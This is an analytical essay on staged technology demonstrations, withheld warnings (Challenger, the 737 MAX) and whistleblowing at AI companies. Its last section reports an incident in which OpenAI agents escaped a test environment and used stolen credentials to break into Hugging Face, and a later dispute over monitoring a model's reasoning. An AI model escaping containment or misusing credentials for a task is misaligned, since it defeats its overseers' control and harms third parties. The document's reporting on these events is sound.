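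The experiment was real, but it was easy for the perceptron, which grouped images by how much they overlapped on its grid of light sensors, not by their shape. Squares on the same side of the grid overlap much more than squares on opposite sides. If Rosenblatt had mixed squares with triangles of about the same size and placed them at random, the perceptron could not have told them apart. Readers of the newspaper reports, which said the machine was on its way to consciousness, would not have guessed that it would fail this test.

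In *Principles of Neurodynamics*, Rosenblatt (1961) blamed the popular press, which he compared to "a pack of happy bloodhounds," and cited a Tulsa headline about a Frankenstein monster. He also wrote that a perceptron was primarily a model of the brain, not an invention for recognizing patterns, and admitted that the early reports had lacked mathematical rigor.

Rosenblatt's complaint about the press is only partly fair. According to the Times, he had said that later perceptrons would recognize people and call out their names. In 1959 he wrote that the machine was "capable of having original ideas." Open Book Collective's *Perceptron*, a description of a recent book on the machine, divides the blame among Rosenblatt, his financial supporters and the press. An experiment with squares in 1958 was not evidence that neural networks would recognize faces and translate speech, although they now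 do both.

The Navy, which funded the work, wanted the publicity too. Marshall Yovits, who was responsible for the funding at the Office of Naval Research, later told an interviewer that both his office and Rosenblatt's laboratory had welcomed the coverage because a government organization needs public support to continue its work. He also thought the public had a right to know what the office was doing. The Navy had its own patrons in Congress and among taxpayers, and an exciting machine helped to satisfy them.

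### The Homing Overlay Experiment, 1984

The Army's Homing Overlay Experiment tested whether an interceptor could find a mock Soviet warhead in space with an infrared sensor and destroy it by colliding with it. Earlier interceptors had relied on nuclear explosives because they were not accurate enough to hit a warhead directly. In each of four flights in 1983 and 1984, the Army launched a target from California and an interceptor from Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific. The first three interceptors missed. The fourth hit its target on June 10, 1984, at a combined speed of more than four miles per second.

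In August 1993 the New York Times, citing four former Reagan administration officials, reported that the Pentagon had rigged the successful test. According to the Los Angeles Times' summary of the allegations, *Congress, Soviets Fooled on 'Star Wars,' Paper Says*, the aim was to make the Soviet Union spend tens of billions of dollars countering American missile defenses, but the false information also reached Congress and helped persuade it to pay for them. "The hit looked beautiful, so Congress didn't ask questions," one scientist said.

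The allegation about the fourth test was wrong. GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) found that the interceptor had hit the target, and that the collision, not an explosive charge, had destroyed it. The target did carry a radar beacon, but only so that people on the ground could track it. The interceptor had no receiver for the signal and found the target with its own infrared sensor.

But for the first two tests, the Pentagon had prepared to make a near miss look like a hit to mislead the Soviet Union. This deception plan did not affect the outcome of either test, and the Pentagon dropped it before the third, though some of the equipment stayed on the target. The Pentagon never told Congress about the plan.

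GAO also found that the Army had made the target more visible in infrared because it was unsure how well the sensor would work. GAO thought this was reasonable, but the Pentagon had not told Congress about it either. GAO still concluded that neither the Army nor the Pentagon had misrepresented the interceptor's performance.

This conclusion is sound for the collision, but not disclosing that the target was enhanced is harder to excuse. Hitting an enhanced target proves that the guidance worked. It doesn't show whether the sensor would have found an ordinary warhead, which a member of Congress would have wanted to know before voting to spend billions on missile defense.

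An unnamed officer told the New York Times that the deception "wasn't designed to deceive Congress." That may be true, but a faked hit would have misled Congress as well as Moscow. In the cheap-talk models, a second audience can discourage exaggeration. It did not do so here, because an impressive result would have served the Pentagon with both audiences by worrying Moscow and encouraging Congress to pay. A classified briefing for a few members of Congress could have kept the plan secret from Moscow without deceiving the people who controlled the budget.

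The Army has since told the story more favorably. The Eagle's *The Homing Overlay Experiment* (2007), by the historical office of the Army's missile defense command, says that to make the test "as realistic as possible," the Army waited to launch the interceptor until ground radars had detected the target. It quotes the finding that nobody had rigged the test but mentions neither the deception plan nor the more visible target. It also acknowledges the three earlier flights and says they supplied 90% of the data the Army needed, which is a fair point because engineers can learn a lot from a failed test.

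Of the early demonstrations, this one has the best claim to having proved that something was possible. The Army wanted to know whether one object could hit another in space without nuclear explosives, and the hit showed that it could. But one hit in four flights doesn't show that the interceptor was reliable. Even if the four flights had been identical, the result would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 80%.

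### Videos from Tesla and Google

In October 2016 Tesla published a video of a Model X driving itself through streets near Palo Alto, California. Tesla opened the video with a statement that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons and was not doing anything. The company had just begun selling an option called "Full Self-Driving Capability," so the audience included people deciding whether to buy it.

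In a July 2022 deposition, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, explained how the team had made the video. He said the car had followed a predetermined route that the team had mapped in three dimensions. Drivers had taken over during test runs, and a car had hit a fence while the team was trying to show that it could park itself. The deposition was part of a lawsuit over a 2018 crash that killed a Tesla driver. Reuters reported the testimony in January 2023, and Tesla settled the lawsuit in 2024.

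Elluswamy testified that the company had intended to show what it could build into the system, not what customers could get in 2016. That is a reasonable purpose for a demonstration, but the company did not state it in the video, and a buyer could easily have taken the video as evidence of what the car on sale could do.

On December 6, 2023, Google released a video in which its new AI model, Gemini, seemed to watch a person's hands and talk about what they were doing. When the person silently made three gestures, a voice identified the game as rock, paper, scissors. Google disclosed in the video's description that it had shortened the model's answers and reduced the delays. It did not mention there that it had used still images and written prompts instead of live video and speech, which it confirmed to Bloomberg the next day. For the game, its staff had shown the model all three gestures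 at once and hinted that it was a game.

Google had published these prompts in a developer blog post the day it released the video. Oriol Vinyals, a leader of the Gemini project, said that the prompts and outputs were real and that the team had made the video to inspire developers. A developer who read the post could judge the model fairly well, but many more people watched the video, and anyone who saw only that would have thought Gemini could follow a live conversation.

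### Suspicious viewers and regulators

By 2025 some viewers had started to assume that robot demonstrations were fake. In November the Chinese carmaker XPeng presented a humanoid robot that walked so naturally that many people suspected there was a person inside. Like the honest teams in Dye's model, XPeng suffered because others might be hiding something. The company cut open the covering of the robot's leg on stage to reveal the machinery. This proved that the robot was a machine, but not that it could walk as well on an unfamiliar floor.

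The robotics company 1X was more open about human help. It began taking orders for its $20,000 household robot, Neo, in October 2025. Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal reported that a person wearing a virtual-reality headset had controlled everything she saw the robot do, including putting three items in a dishwasher, which took five minutes. Buyers could learn from this less impressive demonstration what they would be getting, which a polished film might have hidden.

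Regulators have mostly pursued false statements about AI rather than staged demonstrations. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI. In January 2025 it found that Presto, a restaurant technology company, had claimed its drive-through voice system eliminated human order taking, although people had to step in on the vast majority of orders. The SEC did not fine Presto.

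In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors. Saniger had raised more than $42 million by presenting the app as able to complete purchases with AI. According to the indictment, the app's automation rate was effectively zero, and contractors in the Philippines and elsewhere completed the purchases by hand.

Regulators have also acted against untested or misleading marketing claims. In early 2025 the Federal Trade Commission finalized an order requiring DoNotPay to pay $193,000 after it advertised a "robot lawyer" without ever testing whether the product's work was as good as a human lawyer's. In December 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles found that Tesla's use of the name "Autopilot" was misleading and threatened to suspend the company's license to sell cars. Tesla changed its marketing, and the department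 dropped the threat in February 2026.

Most of these penalties were tiny compared with what a successful demonstration can bring in. The law also makes omissions harder to punish than false statements. In 2024 the US Supreme Court held that investors can sue over half-truths, but not pure silence, under the main securities antifraud rule. A company that claims its car is driving itself therefore takes a greater legal risk than one that shows the car moving and says little about it.

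### What a demonstration should state

A few facts would have made all of these demonstrations more informative. A team should state how many times it tried, including rehearsals, and how many attempts failed. It should say who chose the inputs and whether anyone adjusted the system for them. It should also disclose any human help, such as a remote operator, a hint in the prompt or a driver who took over, and any editing that removed a delay or a mistake. If it made the conditions easier than in real use, as the Army did with its target, it should explain how.

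These facts need to reach the people who see the demonstration. People watching a video don't learn them from a blog post for developers, and an agency that has already paid learns them too late from a technical paper published a year later.

Such a statement need not be long or spoil the demonstration. Tesla could have added one sentence to its opening text to disclose that the car was following a route mapped in advance and that drivers had taken over during earlier runs.

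## Accident inquiries in which the customer's wishes shaped the warning

Staged demonstrations avoid the conditions in which a system might fail, but accidents happen in those conditions, and the inquiries that follow can often establish who knew about the danger beforehand. Two of the fullest records cover the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 and the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner within five months in 2018 and 2019. In both cases, people working for the supplier knew about a limit of the system, and disclosing it fully might have caused a delay or an expense that an important customer did not want.

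### The night before Challenger's launch

Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's solid-fuel boosters for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. It made each booster in segments and sealed each joint between segments with two rubber O-rings. If hot gas got past the primary ring, the secondary ring had to stop it. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* reconstructs what happened on January 27, 1986, after Thiokol's engineers in Utah heard that the temperature at the launch site in Florida might fall to 18°F overnight.

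The engineers were worried about timing. When a booster ignites, the pressure bends the joint and widens the gap that the rings have to fill. Roger Boisjoly, who worked on the seals, trusted the secondary ring as a backup for only about the first 170 milliseconds. Cold rubber is harder and moves more slowly, and Boisjoly compared using it to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. On a cold morning, the primary ring might still be moving into place when the secondary ring stopped being dependable.

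On the coldest launch so far, in January 1985, the O-rings had been at about 53°F. Gas had blown past a primary ring in each booster and turned the grease behind it jet black. But some gas had also blown past on a flight at 75°F, though less. When someone on the call asked Boisjoly to quantify the effect of cold, he couldn't, though he had been trying to get the data since October.

On a teleconference that began at about 8:45 p.m., Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F. Joe Kilminster, who ran the company's booster program, supported him. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, objected that the secondary ring would seal even if the primary was slow, and that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch. He later acknowledged possibly saying that the shuttle might have to wait until April. George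 Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was "appalled" but would not launch against Thiokol's advice.

Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately, and the Thiokol group stayed off the line for half an hour. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept objecting, Thompson with a sketch of the joint and Boisjoly with photographs of the blackened grease, until each saw that he was not persuading the managers. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, made the decision, relying on tests in which rings had sealed even with large pieces cut out of them. The tests suggested that a ring could survive three times the worst erosion so far. At about 11 p.m., Kilminster read out a recommendation to launch. A NASA official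 asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

The warning went no further up the launch chain. Around 11:30 p.m., Mulloy discussed the weather with Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager, because rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes, but he did not mention the seals. He testified that the seals were an issue for his own level, and that Thiokol and Marshall had resolved it. Aldrich, his superior Jesse Moore and the launch director all said they had not known of Thiokol's objection. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* recounts that the shuttle exploded 73 seconds after launch with seven people aboard.

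### The burden of proof

Lund told the commission that Marshall had always made Thiokol prove that its boosters were ready to fly. That evening, he said, the company was trying to prove that they were not, and it couldn't. The reversal mattered because the evidence was limited. Thiokol's managers called the temperature data inconclusive when they recommended launching. NASA accepted their recommendation, though it had treated the same data as too weak to justify a delay.

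Customer pressure was not the only reason the warning failed. The engineers could also have made a stronger case. Much of the argument was about two launches with seal damage, one cold and one warm, and nobody compared the launches that had damage with those that didn't. All four of the coldest launches had seal damage, compared with three of about 20 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four would be among the seven damaged launches was less than 1 in 200.

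The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's management reversed its position at Marshall's urging, and against its engineers' views, "in order to accommodate a major customer." The people involved disagreed about Marshall's influence. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, testified that the company "was directed to reassess" its data. Mulloy denied directing anyone to do so. Mason said that Mulloy's and Hardy's remarks had made little difference to him, and Hardy thought the discussion had been much like those before other flights.

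Engineers and managers also disagreed about how reliable the shuttle was as a whole. Feynman, a physicist on the commission, found in his appendix, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. The chance of losing at least one shuttle in the first 25 flights was about 1 in 4,000 by management's estimate and more than 1 in 5 by the engineers'. By the time the program ended in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

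Feynman suggested two explanations for management's figure. NASA may have wanted to look perfect to the government to keep its funding, or managers may have "sincerely believed it to be true" (reprinted in Laboratorium, 2003) because they hardly communicated with their own engineers. The figures alone can't distinguish between the two.

### Vaughan's normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan defended an explanation closer to Feynman's second in her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*. She argued that the managers had neither broken NASA's rules nor knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. For years, engineers had found seal damage that the design was not supposed to allow, analyzed it, concluded that there was still a safety margin, and flown again. Each safe return made the next damaged ring look more ordinary. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in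 which a group gradually comes to accept what its original standards would have ruled out. On her account, the people on the teleconference made a terrible mistake while following their usual procedures.

Much of the commission's record fits this explanation. In July 1985, seal damage led to a formal constraint on further launches, but Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger. His office did not classify O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it sent Aldrich no anomaly reports about it. In readiness reviews, the office eventually noted only that erosion had happened again and was not a concern. Even Boisjoly had been comfortable flying under normal conditions. Marshall set up the teleconference within hours of hearing about the engineers' worries, which suggests it was not trying to hide the danger.

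Routine explains the reversal less well, because Thiokol's engineers had already departed from their routine by recommending a delay. Boisjoly said no engineer in the room spoke in favor of launching, before or after the private discussion, and Lund said he had never heard such comments from Marshall. Thiokol was negotiating its next booster contract with NASA at the time.

A defender of Vaughan can answer that Marshall often questioned its contractors closely, and that a 53°F limit was inconsistent with Thiokol's earlier advice. McDonald, who wanted to delay the launch, could see why NASA objected to that figure, but not how it could accept a recommendation to fly below 40°F, which he understood to be the lowest temperature the booster was supposedly qualified for.

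In 1999 the sociologist Charles Perrow criticized Vaughan for emphasizing culture at the expense of power. Managers had the authority to overrule the engineers and did so. Another objection is that not everyone had come to see the damage as normal. According to the Online Ethics Center, Boisjoly sent Lund a memo about the seals on July 31, 1985, warning that a failed joint could kill the crew.

Vaughan accepted that NASA was under pressure, but she thought people had become so used to tight schedules and budgets that they no longer noticed how these affected their judgment. This makes her theory harder to test, since pressure that nobody notices leaves no orders or complaints in the files. But it gained support in 2003, when the board investigating the loss of the shuttle Columbia found that NASA had, in much the same way, come to accept pieces of foam hitting the shuttle.

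Vaughan's account better explains why NASA was still flying with damaged seals in 1986, while pressure from the customer better explains why Thiokol changed its recommendation within half an hour. If routine were enough to explain the reversal, Thiokol would probably have given way just as readily to an equally forceful objection from someone with no say over its contracts, but the inquiry had no such case to compare.

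### The 737 MAX and simulator training

Airlines with older 737s wanted their pilots to be able to switch to the 737 MAX after a short computer course, without time in a flight simulator. This was reasonable, because simulator sessions are expensive and an airline can schedule its crews more easily if they can fly all its planes. Boeing had a financial incentive to meet this demand. In December 2011, years before the MAX flew, it agreed by contract to cut the price of each MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines by $1 million if pilots needed simulator training. In the United States, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, an office of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), decided whether they needed it.

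The MAX had larger engines, mounted farther forward, which tended to push its nose up in some maneuvers. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, and in both crashes a false reading made it push the nose down repeatedly.

MCAS was a new automatic system, which could have been a reason to require more training. Minutes of a June 2013 Boeing meeting record the concern that presenting it as a new function might have a greater impact on certification and training. Staff proposed describing it outside the company as an addition to an existing system.

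In March 2016 Mark Forkner, a Boeing technical pilot, asked the Aircraft Evaluation Group to let the company remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, saying it operated only far outside normal flight. At the time, Boeing was extending MCAS to lower speeds and making it more powerful. In November, after seeing it activate at low speed in a simulator, Forkner told a colleague in a chat message that he had unknowingly lied to the regulators. Forkner did not correct the group's understanding, and in January 2017 he asked it to delete MCAS from its report on training as well. The group did, so MCAS was missing from airplane manuals and training materials, according to the Justice Department's account in the Deccan Herald.

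The design changed during this exchange, so a description that had been accurate became misleading. The pilots could then deceive the group just by failing to update it.

### What the House report and the settlement established

The main congressional inquiry into the 737 MAX crashes took 18 months and collected about 600,000 pages of records. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blames the crashes on engineers' faulty assumptions, a lack of transparency by Boeing's management, and grossly insufficient oversight by an FAA that had become too close to the company. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* quotes the report's finding that Boeing withheld "crucial information" from the FAA, airlines and pilots. Democratic staff wrote the report, and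 the committee's Republicans called it partisan. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the rules, which the committee's staff took as evidence that the rules were inadequate.

In January 2021, prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States but agreed to defer the case for three years. In the *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group, which then based its training decision on incomplete and inaccurate information. The agreement described the misconduct as neither widespread nor facilitated by senior management. It also noted that other Boeing employees had told the FAA officials responsible for airworthiness about the expanded MCAS, though the office that decided on training did not have this information.

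Boeing's own statement, which Aviation & Defence Universe reposted, attributed the case to the conduct of two former employees. That is compatible with much of what the House staff found, because managers can set a goal of avoiding simulator training, and make its importance obvious, without asking anyone to mislead a regulator. The agreement is also limited evidence, because Boeing and the prosecutors negotiated its wording and both had something to gain from a narrow account that avoided a trial. In March 2022, a jury acquitted Forkner, the only person to face criminal charges over the MAX, of fraud. His lawyers had argued that Boeing's engineers never told him about the change to MCAS.

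Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, of which $243.6 million was a criminal penalty. Most of the rest was compensation for airlines, and $500 million went to the families of the victims. The penalty equaled what Boeing, by its own estimate, had saved by not having to provide simulator training. A fine equal to the savings is too small to deter a company that has any chance of getting away with a deception. The crashes cost Boeing far more than the fine, but a company that doesn't expect a crash will not take that cost into account.

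It is less certain that fuller disclosure would have prevented the crashes. In October 2022, federal judge Reed O'Connor held that Boeing's conspiracy had directly harmed the victims, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. Pilots who had practiced for an MCAS failure in a simulator would have had a better chance. But the Ethiopian Airlines plane crashed even after Boeing and the FAA had responded to the first crash by telling airlines how to handle such a failure, so better training might not have been enough without a safer design.

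### The criminal case up to 2026

The three-year agreement was due to end on January 7, 2024. Two days earlier, a panel came off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. In The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the families' lawyer presents this as proof that Boeing had ignored its obligations. In May the Justice Department decided that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to set up an adequate program to prevent fraud. Boeing said it had honored the terms, but in July it agreed to plead guilty. O'Connor rejected the plea deal in December, objecting to its process for choosing an independent monitor.

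In May 2025 the department agreed not to prosecute, on condition that Boeing pay $1.1 billion and take remedial measures. It argued that a trial might end in an acquittal and spare the company any further punishment. O'Connor found this "unserious," according to The Texas Lawbook, because Boeing had already signed a confession. He also wrote that the deal did not secure the accountability needed to keep passengers safe, Fortune (2025) reported. But he concluded that the government had not acted in bad faith and that he could not block the dismissal merely because he disagreed with it. He dismissed the charge on November 6, 2025.

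Some of the families appealed. In the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), decided on March 31, three judges held that the department had not violated the families' rights and that the court had no power to review whether dropping the case served the public. In April, Chiem (2026) reported in *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal* that families had asked the full court to reconsider. In August, Finn (2026) reported in *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* that Boeing had admitted in open court that it was fully responsible for the Ethiopian Airlines crash. Responsibility for the crash is separate from the fraud case against the company, which no jury has heard.

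### Judging a warning after the crash

Like the A-12 investigators, the Rogers Commission could check testimony against documents. Mulloy testified that everyone at NASA had known about the O-ring problem and that it was in the records of the readiness reviews. The commission searched several inches of paper from Challenger's reviews and found no mention of the problem. But it also depended on people volunteering information. According to the Online Ethics Center, McDonald alerted the commission to the teleconference.

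The commission also knew that the hazard was real, but knowing an outcome distorts people's judgment. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of obscure historical events and told some readers how the events had ended. Those readers rated that ending as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it.

The same problem affects what witnesses say they would have done. The launch director told the commission that he would not have launched at that temperature if he had known about the 53°F limit. He may be right, and the commission thought a launch very unlikely if the decision-makers had known all the facts. But that same morning Rockwell, which built the orbiter, worried that ice on the pad made a launch unsafe, and NASA launched anyway. According to the commission, the officials had not clearly understood Rockwell's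 concern. They might also have misunderstood a warning about the seals.

A single outcome is also weak evidence of the odds. Suppose a launch in such cold had a 1 in 4 chance of destroying the shuttle. The decision to launch would have been just as bad if Challenger had returned safely, but NASA would probably have counted the flight as evidence that cold was harmless, and Boisjoly would have found it harder to object the next time.

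Boeing's assumptions about how quickly pilots would react to MCAS look much worse after two crashes than they did when the FAA accepted them. But the criticism of Boeing for what it left out, like the criticism of Teller's letters, doesn't depend on the outcome. The Aircraft Evaluation Group needed an accurate description of MCAS to decide on pilot training.

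## Dismissals, resignations and whistleblowing at AI companies

Outsiders depend on insiders for much of what they know about how AI companies handle bad news, just as the Rogers Commission depended on Allan McDonald to alert it to the Challenger teleconference. Most insiders who have spoken publicly did so after resigning or losing their jobs.

Some insiders disclosed a fact that their company had concealed. For example, an employee might reveal that a system card omits a failed safety test, and others can check that claim against the test records. More often, insiders publicly disagreed with a policy, such as the decision to keep building more capable models. Only the first group gives evidence that a company hid a limit, though newspapers tend to call both groups whistleblowers. A researcher who resigns because they think AI is advancing too fast may be right without knowing anything that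 the company hasn't published.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign and expected to give up equity he estimated at about 85% of his family's net worth.

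Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the provision, and that it embarrassed him. Vox then published company documents, including 2023 incorporation papers for the entity that held the equity. Altman had signed these papers, which gave OpenAI broad power to cancel the equity. The documents establish that the threat was real, but not that OpenAI ever carried it out or that Altman read every clause. Within days, OpenAI released most former employees from the promise. Anthropic had also used such clauses in some severance agreements. Its cofounder Sam McCandlish acknowledged this in July 2024 and said the company would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns.

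Like the patron in Dye's model, outsiders couldn't tell whether people who left OpenAI quietly had nothing to report or were holding something back. They were worse off than the patron because they didn't know about the agreements and so had little reason to be suspicious. Kokotajlo's refusal is good evidence that he was sincere, since he expected to lose a great deal by keeping his freedom to criticize, but it doesn't show that his criticisms were correct.

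In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers said they had complained to the SEC that the company's severance and nondisclosure agreements were illegally restrictive, according to Press Herald (2024). Senator Charles Grassley, who had pursued the A-12 case in the 1990s, pressed OpenAI to show that it wasn't silencing staff. OpenAI said that its policies protected employees' right to make such complaints and that it had already changed its exit terms. This complaint bears more directly on disclosure than most of the cases that followed, and a regulator can read the agreements and decide whether they break the law.

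### The "right to warn" letter

On June 4, 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence." Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) quotes their claim that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight." The signers also argued that ordinary whistleblower protections are too narrow because they mostly cover illegal acts, while many AI risks involve nothing illegal. They wanted companies to stop punishing criticism and to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organization. They also wanted protection for employees who publicly share "risk-related confidential information after other processes have failed."

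This last demand is the hardest for a company to accept, because each employee would decide when the other processes had failed, and the company could not undo a public disclosure. The letter did say that employees should first use a confidential route if an adequate one exists. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and agreed that debate about the technology was important.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the letter's signers called OpenAI reckless but gave few details. The complaint is fair as a point about evidence, since the letter doesn't identify a particular danger that anyone had hidden. But people bound by confidentiality agreements would have to break them to describe in detail what they had been forbidden to disclose.

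Kokotajlo did supply one fact that others could check. He told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the approval of a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft denied using the model there, then admitted it had. Warren and Trahan, two members of Congress, raised the episode in a letter to Altman. Of the 2024 cases, this is the clearest disclosure of a concealed fact, and because of Microsoft's admission it does not rest on Kokotajlo's word alone.

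That July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had rushed out its model GPT-4 Omni to meet a May release date, despite employees' concerns about the schedule. A spokesperson told the Post, "We didn't cut corners on our safety process," but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. Both accounts may be accurate, because a team can complete every required test in a week and still miss problems that it would have found in a month.

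### Aschenbrenner's dismissal

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He said he had shared a brainstorming document about future safety measures with three outside researchers for feedback, after checking it for anything sensitive. He also said that when he asked what in it was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028.

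Aschenbrenner thought the real cause of his dismissal was a memo. He had warned colleagues that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop a foreign government from stealing its models, and after a security incident he sent the memo to some board members. He said that personnel staff gave him a warning for sending it, and that OpenAI later told him the memo was why he was being dismissed rather than warned again. OpenAI denied that his concerns, including those he took to the board, had led to his departure. It also disputed his description of its security, and said it had dealt with the incident and told the board about it before he joined.

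He admits sharing the document, so the disagreement is over how serious that was and whether the memo made the punishment harsher. A company can enforce a real rule against someone mainly because they annoyed it. Finding out whether this happened would require knowing how OpenAI treated other employees who showed outsiders a similar document but hadn't criticized the company's security.

### Research on risks and jobs

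Employees can also leave because the company won't let them publish. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on people trying to publish research about the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most work. He said the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. He estimated that about half of the roughly 30 people working on AGI safety had left, though he couldn't speak for each person's reasons. OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record and believed in its scientific approach to risk.

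Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on preparing for AGI and left in October 2024, made a milder complaint. He wrote that some limits on publishing are reasonable in industry and that he had helped write OpenAI's own, but that they had become too much for him. Brundage had less of a quarrel with the company than Kokotajlo did, so his agreement that the limits were tight carries some weight. Neither man's statement reveals what the unpublished papers contained. OpenAI's internal record of the drafts researchers submitted for review and the changes reviewers requested would be much better evidence.

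The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025. In December, Wired reported that he had told colleagues in a parting message that the economic research team faced a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's de facto advocacy arm. People familiar with the team told Wired that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish findings about AI's economic harms, such as lost jobs. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied in an internal memo that the company should not avoid hard subjects, but that it should build solutions as well as study problems because it also puts AI into the world. OpenAI said that its economists did rigorous work and that it had expanded the team's scope.

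Kwon's position is defensible for a company, but it gives economists a reason to hold back a finding until someone has a solution to go with it. Admiral Calvert had much the same reason for keeping the A-12's overrun from the Navy's acquisition chief. OpenAI was not avoiding the subject of jobs altogether, however. That same September it published a benchmark comparing its models with professionals in 44 occupations, though a benchmark that shows models doing skilled work is also good advertising. Wired did not identify a finished study that OpenAI had suppressed, so the case is better evidence of a disagreement about the team's purpose than of a hidden result.

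An older dispute at Google is easier to assess because the disputed paper is public. In late 2020, Google managers asked Timnit Gebru, who co-led its team on AI ethics, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the Google employees' names from it. She set conditions for agreeing. Google then announced that it had accepted her resignation, but she said it had fired her. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, objected that the paper had ignored too much relevant research. The paper was published in 2021, so readers can judge whether his criticism was fair, but they can't tell from it whether Google held other papers to the same standard.

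### The dismissals of October 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and code. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and let researchers from METR and another safety organization, Redwood Research, examine internal records. The researchers published a detailed report in late August.

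Two OpenAI researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, worked on the company's side of that investigation. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak was METR's technical point of contact. On October 1, OpenAI dismissed both of them and Jasmine Wang, a program manager on its safety team. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures.

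The investigation of the three researchers reportedly began with an article that The Information published on September 1 about Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design was said to improve its performance but make its reasoning harder for humans to see. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation, says that OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and looked for the source. In September its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood, partly through disappearing messages.

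OpenAI had other reasons to worry about leaks that autumn. A few weeks earlier, police had arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging a meeting room.

On October 8 the three published a four-page letter they had sent to OpenAI's safety leadership. They denied leaking concerns about Astra to The Information and denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They urged OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, honor its promise to bring outside evaluators inside the company, and let its safety researchers go on talking to others in the field. They wrote that such abrupt dismissals were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past." They also feared that the company would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside evaluators less access.

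Each of them also posted an account of the reason OpenAI had given.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organizations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
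| Wang | Accessing an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and did not remove it when she asked |

*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that Balesni wrote that he believed OpenAI had dismissed them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation." Wang warned remaining staff that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be dismissed next.

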